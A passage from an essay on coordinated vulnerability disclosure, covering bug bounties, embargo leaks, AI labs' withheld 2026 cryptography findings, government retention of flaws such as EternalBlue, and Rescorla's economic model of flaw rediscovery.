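Coordinated disclosure depends on finders choosing to report flaws they could often sell instead. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started one in 1995, and most large software companies have since followed. OpenAI offers outsiders recognition and a reward for reporting flaws in its systems. Some companies act as go-betweens. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), part of the security firm Trend Micro, buys flaws from independent researchers, tells the makers and gives them 120 days to release a fix.

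A bounty does not by itself protect a finder from being prosecuted or sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows some victims to sue. Testing a copy of a program on one's own computer is usually safe under this law, although copyright law may still cause trouble, as Ferguson feared. Testing a company's website is riskier because it involves accessing the company's computer. Many bounty programmes therefore include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith within stated rules.

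Finders without such a promise have had reason to worry. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority won a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare system at a conference. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The research must aim solely at testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to make that class of product safer. Looking for flaws in a product to extort money from its owner does not qualify. The policy was a real improvement, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

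Some European countries legally protect researchers who report security flaws. Belgium introduced this protection in 2023, and Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who report promptly, do no damage and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. In Belgium, researchers need the consent of the national cybersecurity centre to publish, so those who set the maker a deadline and publish without that consent when it passes may lose their protection.

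### Four objections

Makers sometimes delay fixing flaws they know about. PHP's maintainers could have fixed one of the two flaws much sooner. An outside audit reported it to them in 2024, but they could not agree on a fix because the options risked breaking other programs or creating new weaknesses. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and that work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure", a phrase Constantin (2026) used as a headline.

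Defenders of deadlines can reply that nobody had set one. The repair took about two months once there was a working exploit and a target date. But by then it also had money and outside engineers behind it, so the deadline doesn't fully explain the speed. PHP had only a few developers who understood the relevant code, and a deadline would not have added any. For projects like this, sending a tested patch with the report may do more good than setting a deadline.

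**Embargoes leak.** On October 20 and 21, 2026, ZDI sent reports of six flaws in Linux and related software to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers, apparently by mistake. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of Linux's most senior developers, answered each report by asking why it had gone to a public list. Two of the flaws were in ksmbd, the component involved in the quiet case of 2024.

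One report included a working exploit that let an ordinary user alter the in-memory copies of files they should only have been able to read. An outside company used it to gain full control of several common versions of Linux. On October 24, several of the flaws still had no fix in any released version, although nobody had reported an attack by then (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). The security firm Sysdig used the published details to suggest temporary defences, such as switching off ksmbd where nobody needed it. The leak therefore helped defenders somewhat, but they had to improvise while the exploit was public.

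The usual reply is to keep embargoes short and tell few people. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Linux's developers have gone further and ended embargoes for flaws found with AI. But even an embargo that fails on its last day, as PHP's nearly did, gives defenders weeks to prepare that they would not have had with immediate publication.

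**Bounty contracts can silence finders.** In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh discovered that a website could put a Mac user into a Zoom video call with the camera on. He turned down a bounty because its terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a patch, and gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw before he went public. When he published in July, Zoom first defended the feature responsible, then removed it within about a day. Finders can refuse the money, as he did, but that is harder for those who live on bounties. It would be better for programmes to let finders publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline has passed, so that makers can't use a bounty to keep it secret permanently.

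**Some flaws have no single maker.** Fixing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, required chip makers and operating system makers to coordinate, and Project Zero kept the details under embargo for 216 days. Open-source code raises a similar problem, because maintainers may publish a fix long before the companies that use the code pass it on to users. CyberScoop reported that Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Telling those companies early would help them prepare, but each one could leak the flaw.

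### OpenAI's five stages

The most detailed recent attempt to deal with that last problem came from OpenAI on the day of the PHP patches. Its plan covers critical flaws in widely used software, which it expects AI to find in sharply growing numbers. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. The maintainers, the finders and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also have advanced AI models look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
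2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, and a distributor might adapt the fix to an older version.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the plans for the fix and for publication have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

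The maintainers decide who learns first. They should consider how far an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret, and apply the same criteria to similar organisations. Each organisation they tell receives only the information its work requires, such as a description of what an attack looks like in its logs or a working exploit. The responders reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

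Letting the maintainers choose whom to tell first makes sense, because they know the code and have no customers to favour. But it is also a lot to ask of a small team during an emergency, when large companies and governments have reasons to want to be first.

OpenAI's plan differs from Project Zero's policy on the two points that matter most to the argument for telling the maker first. Project Zero tells almost nobody except the maker and sets a disclosure date in advance, while OpenAI would tell many organisations before the patch and is still asking maintainers and researchers how long the wait should be. OpenAI's approach suits a flaw like PHP's, where thousands of companies had to act at once. But without a date, it relies on the maintainers and their partners to act promptly, and PHP's maintainers had no date in 2024 either.

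## The case for keeping some findings secret

PHP's maintainers needed about two months to repair its flaws once serious work began. Other repairs can take most of a decade, so a deadline of 90 or 30 days makes little sense for them. Some people who strongly support searching for flaws therefore think a small group should keep a few findings secret, perhaps for years.

### Slow repairs and dangerous knowledge

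In the earlier window-of-exposure example, publishing a flaw raised the harm from 1 unit a week to 10 but was worthwhile because the repair came much faster. Suppose instead that the repair means replacing equipment all over the world, and that publication can shorten it only from 300 weeks to 200. Publishing then causes 2,000 units of harm, while keeping quiet causes at most 300, even if attackers already know about the flaw. A warning that leaves out the method might do better than either. If owners respond to it as quickly as they would to full publication, and attackers learn nothing useful from it, the harm is at most 200 units. But a useful warning has to identify what people should stop using, and attackers can read it too.

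The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general worry in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls it a data hazard when the details are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. It is an idea hazard when the general idea is enough, because competent people can work out the rest. Publishing the method for breaking a cipher is a data hazard, and reporting only that the cipher has a weakness is an idea hazard. Bostrom allowed that almost unlimited freedom of inquiry might be the best policy despite the harm it can do, and he did not conclude that people should generally publish less.

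Whether a finding helps attackers more than defenders depends on what each side can do with it. Blaze's master-key attack, for instance, was more useful to a burglar than to a student who couldn't change the locks.

A finder who is unsure how much harm a method could do also has a reason to wait, because they can publish it later but can't take it back once it's published. Silence can do permanent harm too, however. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. If someone sends a medical record under a weak cipher this year, fixing the cipher later won't protect a copy that adversaries have already collected.

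Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to a bug-finding model, limiting access to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Some AI bounties also require confidentiality from testers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

Two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect most traffic on the web. Each relies on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone has published, extremely hard to reverse. In the elliptic-curve method, a user's secret key is a huge number, and the public key is the result of adding a certain point on a curve to itself that many times. Working back from the public key to the secret one on a common 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published attack, far more than all the world's computers could perform.

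A shortcut through that calculation would affect every product that uses the method, however carefully its programmers had written it. Users would have to move to a method with different mathematics behind it. Cryptographers would call the old method "broken" well before a thief could profit from the shortcut. They would use the word even for an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which nobody has the computing power to carry out today.

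On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when" and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

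The companies named no algorithm, but they said the findings did not affect NIST's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to such methods by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

Journalists have reported more details from unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve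 cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. "Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI had heard something of the earlier result, which would make the second discovery less independent than the joint statement implies. Outsiders can't check this while the companies withhold the dates.

The findings have some outside confirmation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, for The Next Web, that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

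People often confuse these findings with the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30. The withheld findings concern methods already in use, while lattices are the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards meant to replace them. Anthropic showed the lattice results privately to several cryptographers before publishing them. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) reports that a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found no practical break of any standard in use.

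Anthropic had also published two attacks in July, which Green (2026) discussed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. One was on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES. The company seems to publish attacks that don't threaten anything people rely on, and to withhold the method when an attack might.

### Two notices on the same day

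The public first heard of the withheld findings on December 2, in two government notices that differed on how urgent the matter was. In one, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They judged that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The NSA issued the other notice alone, and the trade site Design & Reuse reprinted it as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The agency described the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

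Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They are compatible, because a threat can be serious over several years without being immediate or widespread. A military secret sent today, for example, may have to stay secret for decades. But a hospital manager who read both statements could not have known whether to act that week or the following year.

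The NSA also explained that the repair is slow because many devices use cryptography built into their hardware to check that their software is genuine. This cryptography may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so some owners will have to buy new equipment. In June, President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

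Matishak and Martin also reported that the NSA's guidance with the notice told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them. The agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from that list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needed no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in one such curve, P-256, though he added that cryptographers use the word "break" differently from most people. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, collected these hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company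 had been briefed but could not give all the details, and that he advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

By December 7, outsiders had a fairly good idea of where to look, although the method remained secret. That secrecy may still help a good deal, since finding a shortcut is much harder than knowing that one exists. But the companies and the government had contained only the data hazard, not the idea hazard.

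The vagueness also hurt ordinary people. Bitcoin, whose payments depend on elliptic curves, fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that by December 5 a US official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food. Knodel, writing mainly about the rumours that preceded the lattice papers, blames the commentators and wishes that everyone had waited for the disclosure. In that case a full publication was coming, but nobody has promised one for the withheld findings.

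### Caution in disclosure and slower research

The US government seems to have wanted less research as well as less publication. The *Financial Times* reported on December 4 that the NSA had asked the leading AI companies to pause their cryptographic research and confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and officials' fear that China might steal the work, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

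On December 8 the NSA disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency said it was helping the companies protect their research and staff from foreign spies and was not trying to slow technological progress. That doesn't settle whether it asked for a pause in one line of research.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, accepts that finders should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues against slowing legitimate research. She thinks this would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Confidence in cryptography also depends on long and open attempts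 to break it.

In her essay, Goldwasser discloses her business interest in Duality Technologies, which she co-founded and which sells products for computing on encrypted data. The company stands to gain from her call for more cryptography, though her distinction doesn't depend on what it sells. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cited the essay in their joint statement, also have an interest in research continuing.

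A mathematician can keep a discovery secret by not publishing it. Secrecy is harder when an AI model made the discovery, because a company can withhold the method but still sell access to a model that can produce it on request. The companies therefore said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, describes the drawbacks of this approach in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). By December 8, Anthropic had forbidden customers to use its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban applies even to customers the company has vetted for security work. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admitted that they might block legitimate work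 on new ciphers and number theory.

Grubbs fears that engineers will lose access to the models just when they need them to understand the weaknesses and design replacements. Large companies will probably negotiate exceptions, but universities and start-ups will not. The small percentage of sessions affected is not very reassuring, because cryptographers are a tiny share of customers and the rule could stop much of their work without affecting many sessions. Caution about disclosure has already slowed discovery by cryptographers.

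### Why look, and who should know

Some critics object to the search for flaws itself. The writer Graham Lovelace complained that none of the companies had asked whether they should be doing it, and that the government had praised them instead of asking why they were trying to crack secure systems. On this view, the companies created an emergency and left everyone else to deal with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they test models before release to learn what the models can do, and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. This is a good answer for models the company means to sell, because customers would otherwise run the same test. It is less complete for a model that stays inside the company, where the test puts a dangerous secret in writing for the first time. Lovelace's question is a stronger objection to building such capable models than to testing them. The mathematical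 weakness is old, but these companies make the tools, and every improvement in the tools raises the chance that someone will find it.

Other critics accept the search for flaws but object that two companies and a government control the results. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret, and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. He found that academic cryptographers and NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had said very little. He worries that a frightened rush to new systems will cause outages that a planned move would avoid. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, worries more about the NSA's attempt to control cryptographic research than about the findings.

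That control may grow. Grubbs cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive research of this kind, limit what commercial users could do, and give itself privileged access to discoveries. He thinks such measures would give the agency the power over independent cryptography that it has sought on and off for half a century.

These critics have a strong point about checking. Outsiders can judge the lattice papers, but they have to trust the companies and governments about the withheld findings, including the assurance that nothing is urgent. A panel like the one that reviewed the lattice work could examine the withheld findings in confidence and publish only its judgment of how serious they are and how fast people should move. That would give attackers little more help, since they have already read the NSA's list.

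### Flaws that governments keep

The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it has reasons to fix any weakness a company reports to it and reasons to exploit it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them for spying. If it did, the hurried change now under way could have begun years ago. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new doesn't show what the NSA knew.

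The US government makes such choices through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The process became widely known in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it, which the agency denied. The White House published the charter of the process in 2017.

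When an agency finds or acquires a flaw that is not publicly known, representatives of several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. They review the flaws they have kept secret once a year.

The argument for keeping some flaws secret is that a government may learn of a planned attack by using them to break into the plotters' computers, and that the maker would fix the flaws if told about them. The charter presumes that disclosure is usually right. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign partners or contractors can prevent disclosure. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

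OpenAI and Anthropic withheld a method but joined a public call to abandon the cryptography at risk. A spy agency that keeps a flaw secret in order to exploit it can't issue even a vague warning, because its targets might heed it.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could take over a vulnerable computer by sending it specially made messages, without needing a password or a click from the owner. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

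In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release tools stolen from the NSA. One of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw, and the company issued a patch on March 14, 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that scrambled people's files and demanded payment to restore them. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

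Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. According to Grubbs, Smith proposed on December 8, 2026, that governments might reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for their own institutions and national laboratories. The earlier theft raises doubts about whether governments could keep those capabilities secure.

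The NSA specialises in secrecy, yet it failed to keep this secret and warned the maker only after the theft. It may also have exposed some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tools, and suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed.

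Anyone planning to keep a finding secret should therefore ask how long the secret has to last. If the chance of a leak were 10% a year, a secret would have a 34% chance of getting out within four years and a 61% chance within nine, roughly the time left until the American deadlines of 2030 and 2035. Nobody knows the true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. They are not using the findings against anyone, which removes one way the findings could be exposed. But a mathematical method may be easier to steal than a set of software tools, because a person who understands it can leave with it in their head.

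EternalBlue is strong evidence against keeping a flaw secret while doing nothing to repair it. It is weaker evidence against secrecy that gives people time to finish a repair already under way, because each system that moves to new cryptography reduces the damage a later leak could do. That defence depends on the repair continuing at a good pace. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a date for moving their own systems but have not said when, if ever, they will let other cryptographers examine what they found.

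## The doubt that finding flaws makes anyone safer

People who find flaws disagree about whether to publish them, report them privately or keep them secret, but nearly all of them think the flaws were worth finding. In 2004 Rescorla tried to measure whether they were. He combined a simple model of when disclosing a flaw reduces harm with an estimate, from records of old flaws, of the probability on which the answer depends.

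### When disclosure pays

Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher tells the maker, public exploitation begins once the patch is out, and C_pub is the resulting losses to users who have not yet installed it.

If the researcher keeps quiet, attackers may never find the flaw, and then it does no harm. But there is a probability p_r that an attacker rediscovers it. In that case, private exploitation causes harm C_priv, and then the public stage follows as before.

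| | No attacker finds the flaw | An attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher discloses | C_pub | C_pub |
| Researcher keeps quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

Disclosure costs C_pub whatever the attackers do. Silence costs C_priv + C_pub with probability p_r and nothing otherwise. Disclosure therefore has the lower expected cost only if

p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, dividing both sides by the sum of the two costs, if p_r is greater than C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub). If public exploitation would cost 100 and private exploitation 20, disclosure pays only if p_r exceeds 100/120, or about 0.83. If the two costs are the other way round, p_r has to exceed only 20/120, or about 0.17.

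Rescorla expected most flaws to do more harm in the public stage than in the private one. Few attackers know about a flaw during the private stage, and owners install patches so slowly that even valuable targets stay vulnerable for days or weeks after disclosure.

This doubt goes further than Culp's. Culp objected to publishing attack instructions but wanted researchers to tell the maker about flaws. In Rescorla's model, even a private report to the maker leads to C_pub, because the patch reveals the flaw. In 2004 Rescorla could cite only persistent rumours that attackers worked backwards from patches. By 2026 attackers were doing this so quickly that Project Zero changed its rules.

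### Which way the assumptions lean

Rescorla tried to choose assumptions that favoured disclosure, so that a negative result would be more convincing. He acknowledged that his assumption about the order of discovery tends to disfavour it.

| Assumption | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Only attackers rediscover flaws | Disclosure, because a second friendly finder would merely postpone the public stage |
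| Somebody eventually finds every flaw | Disclosure, because it raises p_r |
| Patches never add new flaws | Disclosure |
| Installing patches costs nothing | Disclosure, because a flaw that nobody finds needs no patch |
| A private stage does not make the public stage any milder | Disclosure, because owners patch faster when they know attacks are under way |
| People find flaws in random order | Silence, because it lowers p_r if searchers really look in the same places |
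| Embarrassment does not lead makers to write better software | Silence |

The last assumption excludes one of Schneier's main reasons for publishing. Rescorla left that reason out because he knew of no good data showing the effect and had heard stories of makers who ignored bad publicity.

### Looking for a falling rate of discovery

Rescorla had no direct measurements of rediscovery, so he estimated p_r from the rate at which people found flaws in general. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that anyone ever finds a particular one is the number they find divided by the number the program contains. Nobody knows how many it contains, but the rate of discovery helps to estimate it. In a program that gains no new flaws, the rate should fall as fewer remain to be found, and the steepness of the fall indicates how many there were at the start. If the rate doesn't fall, the program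 may contain far more flaws than people will ever find, and the chance that anyone finds a particular one is tiny.

In the Goel-Okumoto model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, people find flaws at a rate of (N/θ)e^(−t/θ) per month after t months, where N is the original number of flaws and θ is the average number of months before somebody finds one. The chance that somebody finds a given remaining flaw within the next m months is 1 − e^(−m/θ).

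The data came from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST. Rescorla took the edition of May 19, 2003, selected the programs with the most entries and looked up when the earliest affected version of each came out. He discarded the entries he could not date, which left 1,391 vulnerabilities.

He then followed four operating systems over time: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He kept to a single version of each because the new code in later versions brings new flaws. None of the four showed a statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery. He also grouped the flaws by the year they first shipped, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall.

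Failing to detect a fall in the rate of discovery is a much weaker result than showing that the rate was constant. Seven of the eight trend lines Rescorla fitted sloped downwards, though most were too uncertain to rule out chance, and a real decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 39 flaws spread over three years. But the yearly groups were biased towards showing a decline, because a program released in late 2000 could not have had any old flaws by 2003. Rescorla concluded only that the data did not rule out a constant rate.

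He also fitted the model to all the flaws together, ignoring several biases that would exaggerate a decline. This gave the fastest depletion he could get from the data, with θ at 48.6 months. At that rate, people find half the flaws in about 2.8 years, although the paper gives this half-life as 2.5 years in two places and about 3.5 in another. With a half-life of 2.8 years, the chance that someone finds a given flaw is 22% within a year and 71% within five years.

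### If the supply does not run down

Suppose a program contains 10,000 flaws, attackers find ten of them a year, and defenders repair 100. With the same effort, attackers can expect to find 9.9 the following year. Each repair has set off a round of attacks on unpatched machines, and all 100 together prevent one secret discovery every ten years. If the program had contained only 200 flaws, the same repairs would have cut the attackers' finds from ten a year to five.

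A 2004 post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker concluded that, if Rescorla was right, patching was "just a treadmill and not a road to better security". By its author's rule of thumb, commercial code contains about one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines, which would mean thousands in a large product.

Rescorla accepted that p_r, the probability that someone rediscovers a flaw, could not be exactly zero, because people do sometimes rediscover flaws. He thought some flaws might be obvious enough for several people to find, while a much larger pool of flaws stayed hidden and hardly shrank.

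The result is closer if the supply runs down slowly. Attackers then eventually find every flaw, so p_r is 1 and the inequality always favours disclosure. But most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now, so Rescorla discounted future harm by between 3% and 12% a year. With θ at 48.6 months, the expected cost of silence is then 0.89 × (C_priv + C_pub) at the lower rate and 0.66 × (C_priv + C_pub) at the higher. If public exploitation costs 100 and private exploitation 20, silence costs about 107 at the lower rate, compared with 100 for disclosure, so disclosure is slightly better. At the higher rate, silence costs about 79 and is clearly better.

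At the lower rate, disclosure is therefore worthwhile if private exploitation would add more than 12% to the damage done in the public stage. Rescorla doubted that it would add even 10%. He expected heavy use of a flaw to alert administrators, and cited one observer's estimate that flaws known only to attackers became public after about a month.

This is the weakest step in Rescorla's argument. The Cisco flaw stayed private for about three years, and the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five. Those may be extreme cases, but they show that skilled attackers who choose their targets carefully can keep a flaw secret. Rescorla also expected the victims in the private stage to be more valuable on average. For a flaw that a spy agency would want, 12% looks like a low threshold.

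Others thought that worms could make private exploitation much more damaging. Benjamin Franz wrote to Bugtraq that a single worm could do as much damage as thousands or even millions of smaller attacks, so one more worm using a secret flaw might reverse the result. Birger Toedtmann made a similar point on a cryptography mailing list, adding that nobody could take even temporary precautions against a flaw they had never heard of. Rescorla replied that few owners would have patched within five days, so a worm released then would do nearly as much damage as one using a secret flaw. He also pointed out that every major worm until then had used a known flaw. Thirteen years later, WannaCry also used a known flaw, spreading two months after Microsoft released a patch.

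### Whether people look in the same places

Thor Lancelot Simon, another reader of the cryptography list, rejected the idea that people find flaws in random order. In his experience, the flaws he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla first answered that fairly obvious flaws had survived for years in popular programs, which suggested that people did not all look in the same places.

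Jerrold Leichter explained why other people might find the same flaw. Flaws cluster because some kinds of code are hard to get right, and once someone finds a flaw in the code that reads the "To:" line of an email, others start checking how programs read the other lines. New tools also reveal old flaws to everyone who uses them. Leichter concluded that a finder could expect a flaw to stay hidden only if it was unlike known flaws and had not been found with a new technique. Christopher Cramer, a security officer at Duke University, saw the same pattern in cross-site scripting, a way of planting hostile code in web pages. Once people learned to recognise new variants, they tested older software for them.

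In his fullest reply, Rescorla granted for the sake of argument that two people auditing the same code would find the same flaws. Obvious flaws could then survive only in code that nobody had checked properly, so auditors must be covering very little of the code, and rediscovery could still be rare. He still found it plausible that flaws were found in a mostly random order, but he called this an empirical question and wanted to see studies of it. Researchers have since measured rediscovery, and their results vary widely.

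Thin coverage is a good explanation for old flaws, but it doesn't make the estimate of p_r sound. Suppose a program has ten easy flaws, each of which any searcher has a 50% chance of finding, and 990 hard ones with a 0.1% chance each. A second searcher has a 0.6% chance of finding a flaw picked at random from the program. But the first searcher's list will contain about five easy flaws and one hard one, and the second searcher has about a 42% chance of finding a flaw picked at random from that list. In the inequality, p_r is the chance for flaws that somebody has already found, but Rescorla's method estimates the average for all flaws. So p_r may be high for most flaws that researchers report, even if it is close to zero for most flaws in a program.

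### Counting flaws without counting searchers

Rescorla also had no way to measure how hard people were looking. A steady number of discoveries could mean that the supply of flaws was huge, or that it was shrinking while more people searched. Oliver Friedrichs of Symantec argued that much-studied programs had improved. In the early 1990s a researcher could find simple overflows in the internet's core programs, but by 2004 the flaws people were finding in those programs were far more subtle. Friedrichs admitted that he was relying on experience rather than numbers.

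Daniel Whelan compared Rescorla to a man bailing out a leaking ship who stops because the water level has not fallen. The comparison works for a product that keeps gaining new code, but not for a single version of Windows NT, which has all its flaws at release and gains no new ones.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested the decline with much better data. They chose the operating system OpenBSD partly because its entire code history was public. Its developers were also known for their attention to security, so if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, they reasoned, less careful projects presumably would not either. They followed the system for seven and a half years and fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. They combined OpenBSD's own records with four public databases, then used the code history to work out when each flaw first shipped and when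 it was fixed.

They counted 140 flaws, 87 of which were already present in version 2.3. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. By the end of the sixth year, the decline was statistically significant on the same trend test Rescorla had used. They tried seven reliability models, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws.

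The improvement was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the older flaws. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so some of the decline may have come from researchers losing interest in old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That doesn't show which caused the other, but it is a reason not to assume that a count of reported flaws depends only on how many there are to find.

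A shrinking supply of flaws doesn't by itself justify disclosure. If people found about two-thirds of OpenBSD's original flaws over the whole period, and found them in random order as Rescorla assumes, then p_r, the probability that a flaw is rediscovered, was at most about 0.68. That is well above the threshold of 0.17 but below 0.83, so whether disclosure is justified still depends on which stage of exploitation does more damage.

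Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both, although the most recent versions may look safer than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. New code was not consistently better than old code, so developers were removing flaws from their products but not clearly making fewer new ones.

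### Firefox in 2026

In 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws in Firefox each month, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog. By that December, there was no sign in these figures that the supply of flaws was running down. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423, more than in all of 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) credits an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in that month's new version of Firefox.

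The steady rate had reflected what people could find with the tools they had, so it didn't show that a better tool could find hundreds of flaws. Rescorla was right to suspect that many flaws can remain even when the rate of discovery is steady. But attackers with the same tool can look for the same flaws, which makes Leichter's point about new techniques more important than it was in 2004.

Mozilla is optimistic that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. It reports that the model found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found, and reasons that making flaws easier to find hurts attackers most, because they used to gain by spending months on a single flaw. In a footnote, it warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws might then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them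 improve.

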